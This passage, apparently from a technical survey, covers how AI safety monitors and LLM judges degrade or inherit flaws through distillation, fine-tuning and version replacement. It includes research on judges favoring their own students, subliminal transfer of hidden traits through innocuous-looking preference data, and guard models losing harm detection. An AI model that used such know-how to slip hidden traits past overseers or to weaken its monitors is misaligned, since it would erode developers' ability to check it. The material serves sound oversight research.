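Here y is the correct label, q is the student's probabilities at T = 1, and p′ and q′ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the higher temperature. H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ a(i) log b(i), which penalizes the student for giving low probability to labels that have high probability in the target. The weight α sets how much the teacher's probabilities count. The second term is multiplied by T² because its gradient would otherwise shrink roughly as 1/T².

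The second term preserves the teacher's uncertainty and its ranking of the alternatives, even where these are wrong. The first term can keep the student accurate where the teacher errs, but only if y comes from a source other than the teacher. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used only the first term, and their y was the teacher's verdicts with some rule-based corrections, so their loss did little to keep the students from copying the teacher's errors.

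Distillation can work very well. In Hinton and colleagues' first test, a small network made 146 errors on handwritten digits after training on the labels alone. It made 74 when it also learned to match a larger network, which made 67.

### Agreement with the teacher is not accuracy

Developers often report how closely a student agrees with its teacher, because this needs no human labels. For an overseer with two possible verdicts, let t be the teacher's error rate, d the share of cases on which the student disagrees with it, and x the share on which the student disagrees and the teacher is wrong. The student then copies t − x of the errors and adds d − x new ones:

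student's error rate = t + d − 2x

If the teacher is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the student disagrees with it on 50, the student could have corrected 50 errors or added 50. The student's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 15%, even though it agrees with the teacher 95% of the time. Only labels from a source other than the teacher can narrow this range.

For example, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a cyberattack monitor, a classifier with about 350,000 parameters that reads another model's internal activations. An LLM judge produced all of the classifier's labels by working through a series of policy questions about each chunk of a transcript. If uncertain answers led to conflicting verdicts, the judge left the chunk unlabeled, and the researchers excluded it from both the training loss and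 the test.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the small monitor caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks, compared with 72.7% for the much larger Kimi K3. These figures mainly measure agreement with the judge on chunks that the judge found clear. On single requests from separate benchmarks, the small monitor caught 78.7% of harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The lead may have shrunk partly because the small monitor had trained on long sessions. The monitor still learned something useful beyond its teacher's labels. In a replay of attacks that a security firm's own judge had counted as successful, it cut the share of all attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%.

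### Rare categories

Overall accuracy hides losses in small categories. If a student gets every case wrong in a category that makes up 1% of a test, its overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The training loss has the same weakness, because a student can lower it more by improving on common cases than on rare ones.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared their students with the teacher on benchmark prompts that the teacher had not labeled. For labels, they mapped the benchmarks' categories to seven of their own, without checking the result against human judgment. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

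| Category | Test prompts | Teacher (8B) | Qwen2.5-0.5B student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
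| Nonviolent crime | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

On the simpler question of whether to block a prompt, the Qwen student looked almost as good as its teacher. Across the full test, it blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts and 3.8% of harmless ones, while the teacher blocked 73.6% and 4.8%. But the student's F1 score for self-harm was 0.14 lower than the teacher's. DistilBERT nearly matched the teacher on self-harm but scored 0.11 lower on harmful advice, so two students of the same teacher can fall behind it in different categories. The smaller categories have too few test prompts for precise estimates.

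Self-harm was the rarest category in training, with about 1,300 of the 75,000 prompts. To compensate, the researchers multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a limit of 12. Self-harm's weight would be about 7.5. Removing these weights from one small student cut its F1 score for self-harm from 0.573 to 0.196 and its recall on all harmful prompts from 48.7% to 26.0%. Its false positive rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, but only because it flagged fewer prompts overall, so a developer who checked only that rate would have thought the student had improved.

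Similar losses occur in image classifiers. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled networks with identical ones trained on the true labels. In one ImageNet experiment, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, an easier dataset with equally common classes, distillation improved even the worst class, so the damage is not inevitable.

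Sometimes a developer can recover a missing category without retraining. Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier without showing the student any 3s, and it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they raised the student's built-in score for "3", it misclassified only 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Verdicts alone don't include these probabilities, so the same adjustment would probably do much less for a student trained only on verdicts.

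### Fixed rubrics and missing doubt

Llama Guard takes its list of harm categories from the prompt, so a developer can edit the list. The DistilBERT student has seven fixed outputs. Its developer can change the threshold for each, but adding a category or changing a definition requires new labels and more training.

A student that reads instructions could in principle follow a new rubric, but its training may have taught it only the old one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that fine-tuned judges cannot generally replace GPT-4, even though they do well on familiar material. *FairJudge* (2026) reports good results across three benchmarks, so this narrowness may depend on the training data.

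Distillation can also discard useful information about the teacher's confidence. A teacher may give the same verdict at 55% confidence as at 99%, and a student trained only on the verdict cannot learn the difference. Alfano and colleagues left out undecided cases, which avoids teaching the student arbitrary answers but also gives it no direct training on the cases that most need a second look.

A student trained on its teacher's probabilities learns the teacher's misplaced certainty as well as its doubt. In one experiment, Lukasik and colleagues divided 100 image classes into ten groups. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those five, and in all ten groups it gave the right class a lower probability than the teacher did.

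### Bias inherited from the teacher

If a judge favors its own answers, its student may learn to favor them too. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on verdicts and explanations from different teachers. They tested each student on two sets of human preferences, MT-Bench and Arena-Human, and on a filtered version of OffsetBias. In that version, GPT-4 wrote the worse answer in each pair, under instructions designed to make it misleading, off-topic or incomplete.

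| Teacher | MT-Bench | Arena-Human | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 56.5% | 36.0% |

Training on GPT-4's judgments raised the student's agreement with people by about 12 points on both human benchmarks, but it also made the student choose GPT-4's bad answers more often. The usual benchmarks would have shown only the improvement. OffsetBias partly measures how easily polished but wrong answers fool a judge, so a low score doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for GPT-4 itself. But the student scored lower with GPT-4 as its teacher than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that the teacher's own preferences matter.

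Some of the bias came from the explanations. Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only cases on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same verdict, so that the two students differed only in the explanations they learned from. GPT-4's student still did worse on OffsetBias, scoring 18.0% compared with 23.0% for GPT-3.5's student. In its explanations, GPT-4 tended to praise citations and depth, and its student praised similar features in off-topic answers.

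Other inherited biases will depend on the teacher. In *Judging the Judges*, some judges favored longer answers and others favored shorter ones, so their students could pick up opposite preferences.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor a model trained on the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

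Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and A(i) the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for a pair of models is:

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge, the score is 20%. Averaged over two benchmarks, the score with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both. A score of zero means that the students' win rates are the same under both judges, which could also happen if both judges favor the same student.

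The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

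The bias remained strong when it passed through an intermediate model. It was much weaker (5.2%) when students learned from the judge's choices between paired answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

Judges mostly could not recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trying to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Style seems to explain much of the leakage. In a rerun with Gemini 2.0, rewriting answers to remove stylistic cues reduced the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

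Results from Li and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues point to a risk when a developer uses the same teacher model to train both a judge and the chatbot it evaluates. For example, a small judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts may favor a chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers, even though GPT-4 takes no part in the evaluation. Li and colleagues did not test distilled judges, however.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

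Subliminal learning is a less obvious way for a student to acquire a teacher's traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student with the same base model trains only on those numbers, yet often starts naming owls when asked about animals.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether a judge can pass on traits without writing any of the training text. The researchers had a neutral student write number sequences. They calculated how much the probability the judge assigned to each sequence rose when the judge's prompt said it loved a certain animal, then labeled the sequences with the largest increases as preferred and those with the smallest as rejected. Training on these labels raised the student's preference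 for the animal, and swapping the labels lowered it. The effect was weakest for pandas.

That method isolates the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores. Kim and Choi (2026) calculated in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that this subtraction would remove 96% to 99.6% of the judges' total effect in their own setup, so they trained students by reinforcement learning on a judge's full scores for invented syllables or numbers. Transfer appeared in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, at a 5% false discovery rate.

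The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. In several combinations, the animals that students named did not measurably change. The researchers detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. However, judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed some of these traits on to students' answers.

The main experiments in both studies used the probability the judge assigned to a text, but most judges write a grade. Neither study distilled one overseer into another. If the results carry over, the risk would be greatest when teacher and student share a base model, but using different base models may not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects ordinary-looking preference pairs based on how a hidden prompt changes a teacher's preferences.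 Training on the selected pairs can transfer the prompted behavior to different models. Developers train reward models on preference pairs, so checking the data for visible bias may not be enough to prevent this transfer.

### Correcting teacher bias

Correcting a teacher's errors requires information from another source, such as trusted labels. With these, a developer can measure the teacher's accuracy in each category and lower α, the teacher's weight in the loss, where accuracy is poor. In many of Lukasik and colleagues' image tests, such adjustments improved results for the weak groups while keeping the overall gain from distillation. The developer needs enough labeled cases in the rare categories to tell where the teacher is unreliable.

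Liu and colleagues used a second model, the assistant, in place of trusted labels:

1. Have the assistant judge the same cases, and train a scoring model on those where it agrees with the teacher.
2. Keep only cases in which the scoring model finds a clear difference between the two answers.
3. Have the assistant identify serious flaws in both answers and revise the teacher's explanation accordingly.
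4. Train the student on the remaining verdicts and the revised explanations.

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, this raised the student's OffsetBias accuracy from 18.2% to 39.1% and slightly improved its agreement with people. The method assumes that the assistant does not share the teacher's bias and that the two are usually right when they agree. It is sensitive to the cutoff in the second step, since a looser cutoff gave 27.7% and a stricter one 23.9%. Training on Qwen2.5-7B's judgments alone was simpler and did nearly as well on OffsetBias (36.0%, compared with 37.3% for the full method with Qwen as the assistant), but the full method agreed better with people on Arena-Human (60.8% compared with 56.5%).

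Developers can also correct a judge's outputs after training. Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students' answers than wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt did not help. The correction will work only if the calibration cases resemble those the judge later scores.

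A teacher can help keep part of a student's behavior from changing. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a guard model and penalized it for scoring harmless text differently from the original model. Together with extra harmless examples, the penalty halved the false alarm rate on one test to 4.8%, but recall on harmful requests that used persuasion fell by 13 points.

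Trusted labels may exist for one kind of case but not another, such as for English prompts but not for prompts in other languages. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, proposed correcting the teacher with trusted scores on the first kind, then training the student on unlabeled cases of the second. They proved that this method converges to the best available student under their assumptions. They also constructed a case in which direct imitation never converges to that student, even though the teacher is better than every possible student. Their main assumption is that one set of parameters describes correct behavior on both kinds of case, so the guarantee may not hold if a teacher makes mistakes in Portuguese that English prompts never reveal.

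## Fine-tuning an overseer for a new domain, language or input type

A developer can teach an overseer to handle medical questions, another language or images by fine-tuning it on examples of the new material. Even if those examples are harmless and correctly labeled, the overseer may then judge old material differently, which researchers call forgetting.

### Why harmless examples can change old verdicts

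An overseer uses the same weights for old and new material. Consider a simplified guard model that counts two kinds of cue in a prompt, signs of harmful intent (h) and mentions of drugs (m). It flags the prompt if this total is above 1.5:

total = w(h) × h + w(m) × m

Both weights start at 1, and the guard model wrongly flags many medical questions. The developer therefore trains it on harmless medical questions. For each one, the standard update lowers a weight by η × p × (number of cues of that kind), where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the guard model gives to "unsafe". The new questions contain no signs of harmful intent, so only w(m) changes. Suppose it falls to 0.4:

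| Prompt | h | m | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless medical question | 0 | 2 | 2.0 (false alarm) | 0.8 (passed) |
| Request for help with a poisoning | 1 | 1 | 2.0 (flagged) | 1.4 (missed) |

The training fixed the false alarm but also made the guard model miss the poisoning request. Harmful medical prompts in the training data would have pushed both weights back up.

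A model can also keep recognizing harm but respond to it differently. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, chat models still recognized harm but were more willing to comply. An overseer might similarly recognize a harmful prompt but no longer report it in the expected form.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's safety more when the training data is less familiar to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small chat models on general questions and answers, leaving out anything related to safety. The models then fulfilled many more harmful requests. When one of them was trained on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was much smaller. With one model and dataset, changing only the random seed moved the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 73% to 82%, so a single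 training run is weak evidence about a fine-tuning method.

Standard benchmarks can miss damage from fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on a general knowledge test but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests. A developer who fine-tunes an overseer for legal text should therefore retest every language it supports.

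Forgetting is not always severe. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their versions before a stage of further training. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong, then subtracted the number they would expect from lucky guesses:

expected share = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

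Here k is the number of options. For an overseer with two verdicts and 80% accuracy both times, the expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If 7% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, the remaining 3% or so would count as real forgetting. The formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, so it may subtract too much for an overseer that keeps making the same guesses. After this correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and lower than much of the earlier research had found.

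### Three guard models trained on chatbot data

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues reported much worse damage in guard models in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each output as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither.

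| Model | Refused, original | Refused, fine-tuned | Refused, with penalty | Neither, original | Neither, fine-tuned | Neither, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 65% | 90% | 80% |

The researchers also measured how well each model's internal activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. They took the average activation for each group and the typical distance of the group's prompts from that average, which is its spread:

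separation = distance between the two averages / (spread of harmful + spread of harmless)

If the averages are 12 units apart and each group has a spread of 6, the separation is 1. Fine-tuning reduced the separation from 0.68 to 0 in Granite Guardian and from 0.62 to 0.47 in Llama Guard. WildGuard's separation rose from 0.97 to 1.01, even though refusals fell. Its two averages moved 28% closer together, but its spreads shrank by slightly more.

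Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models store their knowledge of harm in a few internal directions, which makes it easy to overwrite. They propose a penalty that discourages movement in those directions during fine-tuning:

1. Run the original model on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and record its activations at several layers.
2. At each layer, find 32 directions that capture most of the variation in these activations, with extra weight on the difference between the two groups.
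3. During fine-tuning, measure how far the activations for these prompts have moved from their original values along each direction.
4. Add λ × penalty to the ordinary training loss, where

penalty = Σ over layers and directions of [F(i) × movement along direction i]²

The weight F(i) is larger for directions with larger activations. The strength λ rises when the training task and the penalty pull the model's weights in opposite directions, and falls when they pull the same way. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts and its separation recovered to 0.55.

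### Lost judgment or lost output format

These refusal rates are rough because each is based on only 20 prompts. WildGuard refused seven before fine-tuning and one after, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59% before and from 0% to 25% after. Granite Guardian's fall from 17 refusals to none is too large to be chance.

Refusal is also an odd measure for guard models, which are meant to label harmful prompts, not refuse them. The original Llama Guard refused only one of the 20 prompts, and 18 of its outputs counted as neither, probably because the keyword search missed its normal labels. After fine-tuning, its refusal rate rose while its internal separation got worse.

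Part of the collapse may be a change in output format, because Alpaca's examples teach a model to answer requests rather than label them. A guard model that starts writing answers is useless as a guard, but it may still recognize harm internally. WildGuard's results fit this explanation. A developer adapting a guard model to a new domain would normally train it on labeled prompts in its usual format, so the study probably overstates the risk of ordinary specialization.

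Granite Guardian's activations may no longer differ between harmful and harmless prompts, in which case restoring its format would not help. Its separation was exactly zero, as were the distance between the two averages and two measures of similarity to the original activations. But four exact zeros are surprising after fewer than 200 small updates. A numerical fault that set every activation to zero would produce the same figures, so the experiment needs to be rerun.

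A larger test of WildGuard gives better evidence that fine-tuning did some damage. Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's outputs on harmful prompts from four benchmarks. It counted 9.2% of the attacks as successful against the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. These percentages fit a test of 392 prompts with 36, 67 and 14 successes, and those differences are too large to be chance. However, the test appears to measure how often WildGuard wrote something harmful, not how often it mislabeled a prompt. A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score.

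The evidence for the penalty has further gaps. Hossain and colleagues do not say whether the 20 test prompts were separate from the prompts used to calculate the penalty. They attribute WildGuard's low attack rate to the distance between its two averages growing from 37.1 to 62.7, but their main results show that distance shrinking from 11.03 to 8.64.

A developer could check whether a fine-tuned guard model has lost its output format by restricting it to its usual labels and comparing their probabilities. If recall returns to normal without extra false alarms on harmless prompts, fine-tuning damaged the model's output format but not its judgment.

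### Judges that learned only one task

Early fine-tuned judges had a similar problem with instructions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* examined four open judges in 2024, including Prometheus, which had learned to score single answers. When asked to pick the better of two answers on another judge's test, Prometheus was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Scoring the two answers separately and comparing the scores raised Prometheus's accuracy to 54.2%.

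The judges also largely ignored changes to their instructions. Two of them kept giving the verdict first even when told to reason first. Prompts that asked about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, produced about the same results as general ones. When the worse answer looked more polished, the four judges chose correctly only 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the judge and test set.

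The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned general language models into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that cannot write text, on the same data as one of the judges. It reached 81.3% accuracy on that judge's own test, almost matching the judge's 82.4%. These judges were built on Llama models from 2023, so newer ones may keep more of their flexibility. The study compared the judges mainly with GPT-4, not with their own base models, so it does not show how much flexibility fine-tuning removed.

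### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge's training data can also go out of date as the models it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using math problems and multiple-choice questions. They collected answers from older, weaker models and newer, stronger ones, then paired right answers with wrong ones from the same model. Judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if they chose the right answer both times, so independent guesses would score 25%.

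They fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods. The table gives the math results for the largest, Mistral-24B, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO):

| Version of the judge | Older answers, new questions | Newer answers, new questions | Newer answers, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 40.8% | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| Trained on older answers | 68.6% | 65.4% | 72.2% |
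| Trained on newer answers | 66.3% | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Trained on older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% | 75.5% |

The judge trained on older answers was 3.2 points less accurate on newer ones. On math, accuracy fell for all nine combinations of model and training method, by an average of 3.6 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with answers from newer models. However, the accuracy of the same three models fell by an average of 3.5 points without fine-tuning. The newer answers seem harder to judge in general, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning made the problem worse.

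Training judges on newer answers still made them more accurate on those answers in all nine combinations, by an average of 4.1 points (range 0.3 to 7.6). On older answers, they lost an average of 1.1 points. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so a change of a point or two in a single combination could be chance. The pattern was similar on the multiple-choice questions, but the changes were smaller.

Continuing to train the old judge worked less well than starting again from the base model. It improved accuracy on newer math answers by 0.0, 0.7 and 3.3 points in the three models, leaving the judges about 4 points behind those trained on newer answers from the start. Judges trained only on newer answers also had higher average accuracy over the two sets of answers in all three models, although Singh and colleagues describe continued training as the more balanced option. The comparison is not quite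 fair, because continued training made one pass through the new data, while training from the base model made three.

New questions lowered accuracy more than new answers did. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on new answers to questions from its training data and 69.7% on unseen questions. The original model did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions were not harder. The judge had probably learned the solutions to some of the training questions. A developer who tests a fine-tuned judge on new answers to training questions could overestimate its accuracy by nine points or more.

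### Adding languages, images and reasoning

The best way to measure the effect of training an overseer on a new language is to test it before and after training, in both the new language and the old ones. This comparison is missing for a recent judge for Indian languages, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026). The company Gnani.AI trained the judge from Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. About 72% of the training examples came from a set of paired answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, with preference labels from Gemini Flash.

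The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. The smaller judge did well for its size, but the researchers give no score for Gemma 4 before training, so it is unclear what the training improved or damaged. RM-Bench is also in English, and the researchers have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak the four languages.

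The judge reasons before it gives a verdict, so it can also fail by reaching its output limit first. When the researchers limited its output to 4,096 tokens, some outputs ended before the verdict, which lowered its score on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 88.3 to 83.7. This happened even though its training had penalized a missing verdict more heavily than any wrong one. A developer who adds reasoning to an overseer should therefore test it at the output limit it will have in use.

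A chat model from the same project went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results but did not require answers in the requested language. In a test where the answer had to come from a given passage, the share of Indian-language questions it answered in English then rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model apparently could still use those languages, because accuracy roughly doubled among the answers in the right script, although these may have been the easier questions. An overseer could also stop using its verdict format if its new training does not reward that format.

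Training a model to reason may also affect some subjects more than others. Harmon and colleagues found that base models trained on worked reasoning made large gains in math and logic, with little forgetting in most subjects. Forgetting was moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. A judge with the same training might get better at checking proofs but worse at recognizing a culturally specific insult, though the study did not test judges.

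The cleanest test of whether training on images changes how an overseer judges text is to compare its verdicts on text-only prompts before and after that training. Comparing Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, which also reads images, would not isolate the effect of images, because Meta built the two from different base models. The Gnani.AI judge underwent the opposite change. Its base model, Gemma 4, can read images, and the researchers froze the part that processes them while training the model to judge text. Its verdicts on images could still have changed, because the trained weights also help interpret the frozen part's output.

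### Limiting what the overseer forgets

*Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. In the simplified guard model at the start of this section, replaying old harmful prompts would have kept the weight on drug mentions from falling so far. The old examples have to cover the abilities the developer wants to keep. When Thede and colleagues replaced legal training data with general data, some abilities held up better and others worse. If the original training data is unavailable, the old overseer could label new examples for replay, but the updated version would then also learn the old overseer's mistakes.

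*Penalties on chosen directions*, like the one Hossain and colleagues propose, need fewer old examples, but they protect only what those examples reveal. In the larger test of WildGuard, the success rate of attacks in the physical-harm category rose from 0% to 10% with the penalty. The increase probably came from a single prompt, and the researchers attribute it to having too few physical-harm examples. A related method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) starts training in the directions that matter least for safety. The tests in that paper and in *RefusalGuard* (2026) used chat models, not overseers.

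*Adapters* leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Training only a small number of parameters does not guarantee that a model will forget little. All three guard models in the Hossain study, including Granite Guardian, used rank-8 adapters. *RefusalGuard* also found that LoRA training on math problems substantially weakened the safety of chat models. Thede and colleagues found that lower-rank adapters forgot less but also learned less of the new domain. Repeated updates can still work well. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to update a small guard model on new kinds of attack, and the model's F1 score on familiar prompts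 stayed at about 85%.

The clearest comparison of these methods comes from self-driving, a field distant from AI oversight. *ContinualDrive* (2026) trained a planner on a series of new conditions and measured its final driving score. The planner started at 0.823.

| Trainable part | No protection | With replay | With restricted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter layers | 0.318 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
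| LoRA | 0.527 | 0.762 | 0.762 |

Neither kind of adapter prevented forgetting on its own, while replay and restricted directions worked about equally well. But the benefit depended on the order of training, and in other orders these protections did not consistently improve the LoRA results. The test is also weak evidence about which method would work best for an overseer.

One advantage of an adapter is that the developer can switch it off. If the system uses the adapter only for new material, the original overseer's verdicts on old material stay the same. The system then needs a way to identify new material, and any mistake sends a case to the wrong version. *LiSA* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping the guard model fixed and storing rules learned from users' corrections in a separate memory. A stored rule that applies too broadly can still change verdicts, so the method uses broad rules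 only when enough corrections support them.

Developers should also check that frozen weights really stay fixed. When Raj and colleagues added Indian-language tokens to a model, they set the gradients of the old token weights to zero. Their training software also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient term − η × λ × old weight

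Here λ is the strength of the decay. The last term kept changing the "frozen" weights even when the gradient term was zero. After 8,000 steps they had drifted by about 4%, and the model's score on a common-sense test had fallen close to chance. The researchers fixed this by restoring the old weights after every step and checking that they matched exactly.

If fine-tuning has already damaged an overseer, a developer can use distillation, which trains the new version to match the old version's output probabilities. Raj and colleagues tried this on an experimental chat model that had stopped giving short, exact answers after further training. Distillation recovered 84% of the lost performance on four question-answering tests, even though its training prompts included no questions of that type. Averaging the weights of the two versions recovered 41%. Distillation also lowered the model's score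 on an instruction-following test by 2.6 points, so a repaired overseer would need the same full set of tests as a newly fine-tuned one.

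## Replacing an overseer with a newer version

Replacing an overseer with a newer version changes many things at once. The new model may differ in training data, training method and sometimes size, and the company that hosts it may also have changed the serving software or default settings. The developer can measure how the verdicts change but can seldom trace the change to one cause, whereas a developer who quantizes or fine-tunes an overseer at least knows which step changed it.

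Yang and colleagues compared judges from two model families in July 2026 and listed four reasons scores may change when the judge is replaced. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, fail on different kinds of cases, or write its verdicts in a form that the surrounding software reads differently. These explanations cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone.

The causes are easier to separate in ordinary grading software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) re-graded stored runs of AI agents with four versions of a benchmark's grader, combining the code from one version with the task data from another. One update had reordered the leaderboard for banking tasks, and the re-grading showed that the code change caused all of the movement. Users of a language model cannot combine one version's training data with another's training method, so they cannot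 separate the causes this way.

### Three replacements on the same proposals

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang published a tightly controlled test of version replacement. They used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions' soundness and identified their flaws. Old and new versions of three open models scored the proposals with the same prompt and settings. Because the researchers ran fixed copies of the weights, no provider could alter a model during the study. They also committed to their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the scores.

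The table gives the main results in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both versions put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. All figures except separation cover 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

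| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Pairs with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen's change was mainly an origin change, in which all scores shift together. The new version scored weak, middling and strong proposals higher than the old version did, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 SD respectively. The old version had scored sound proposals too low, and the new version's leniency did not come from missing flaws, since it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better.

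Even here, recalibration only partly worked. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones, fitted on 40 or more typical proposals, usually removed about three quarters of the average shift. But a conversion fitted on all 220 proposals reduced the variation in the shift between proposals by less than 8%.

Gemma's average change was small, but it changed much more within groups of proposals. Compared with the old version, Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. These shifts nearly cancel out, and the average change could plausibly be zero. Zhang and Yang class this as an order change, meaning that the ranking of cases changes, so recalibration cannot fix it.

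Gemma's new ranking was probably better. Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models in the study. A developer who treated every change in ranking as damage would have rejected the model that agreed most closely with the reviewers.

### A judge that wrote specific reviews but gave one score

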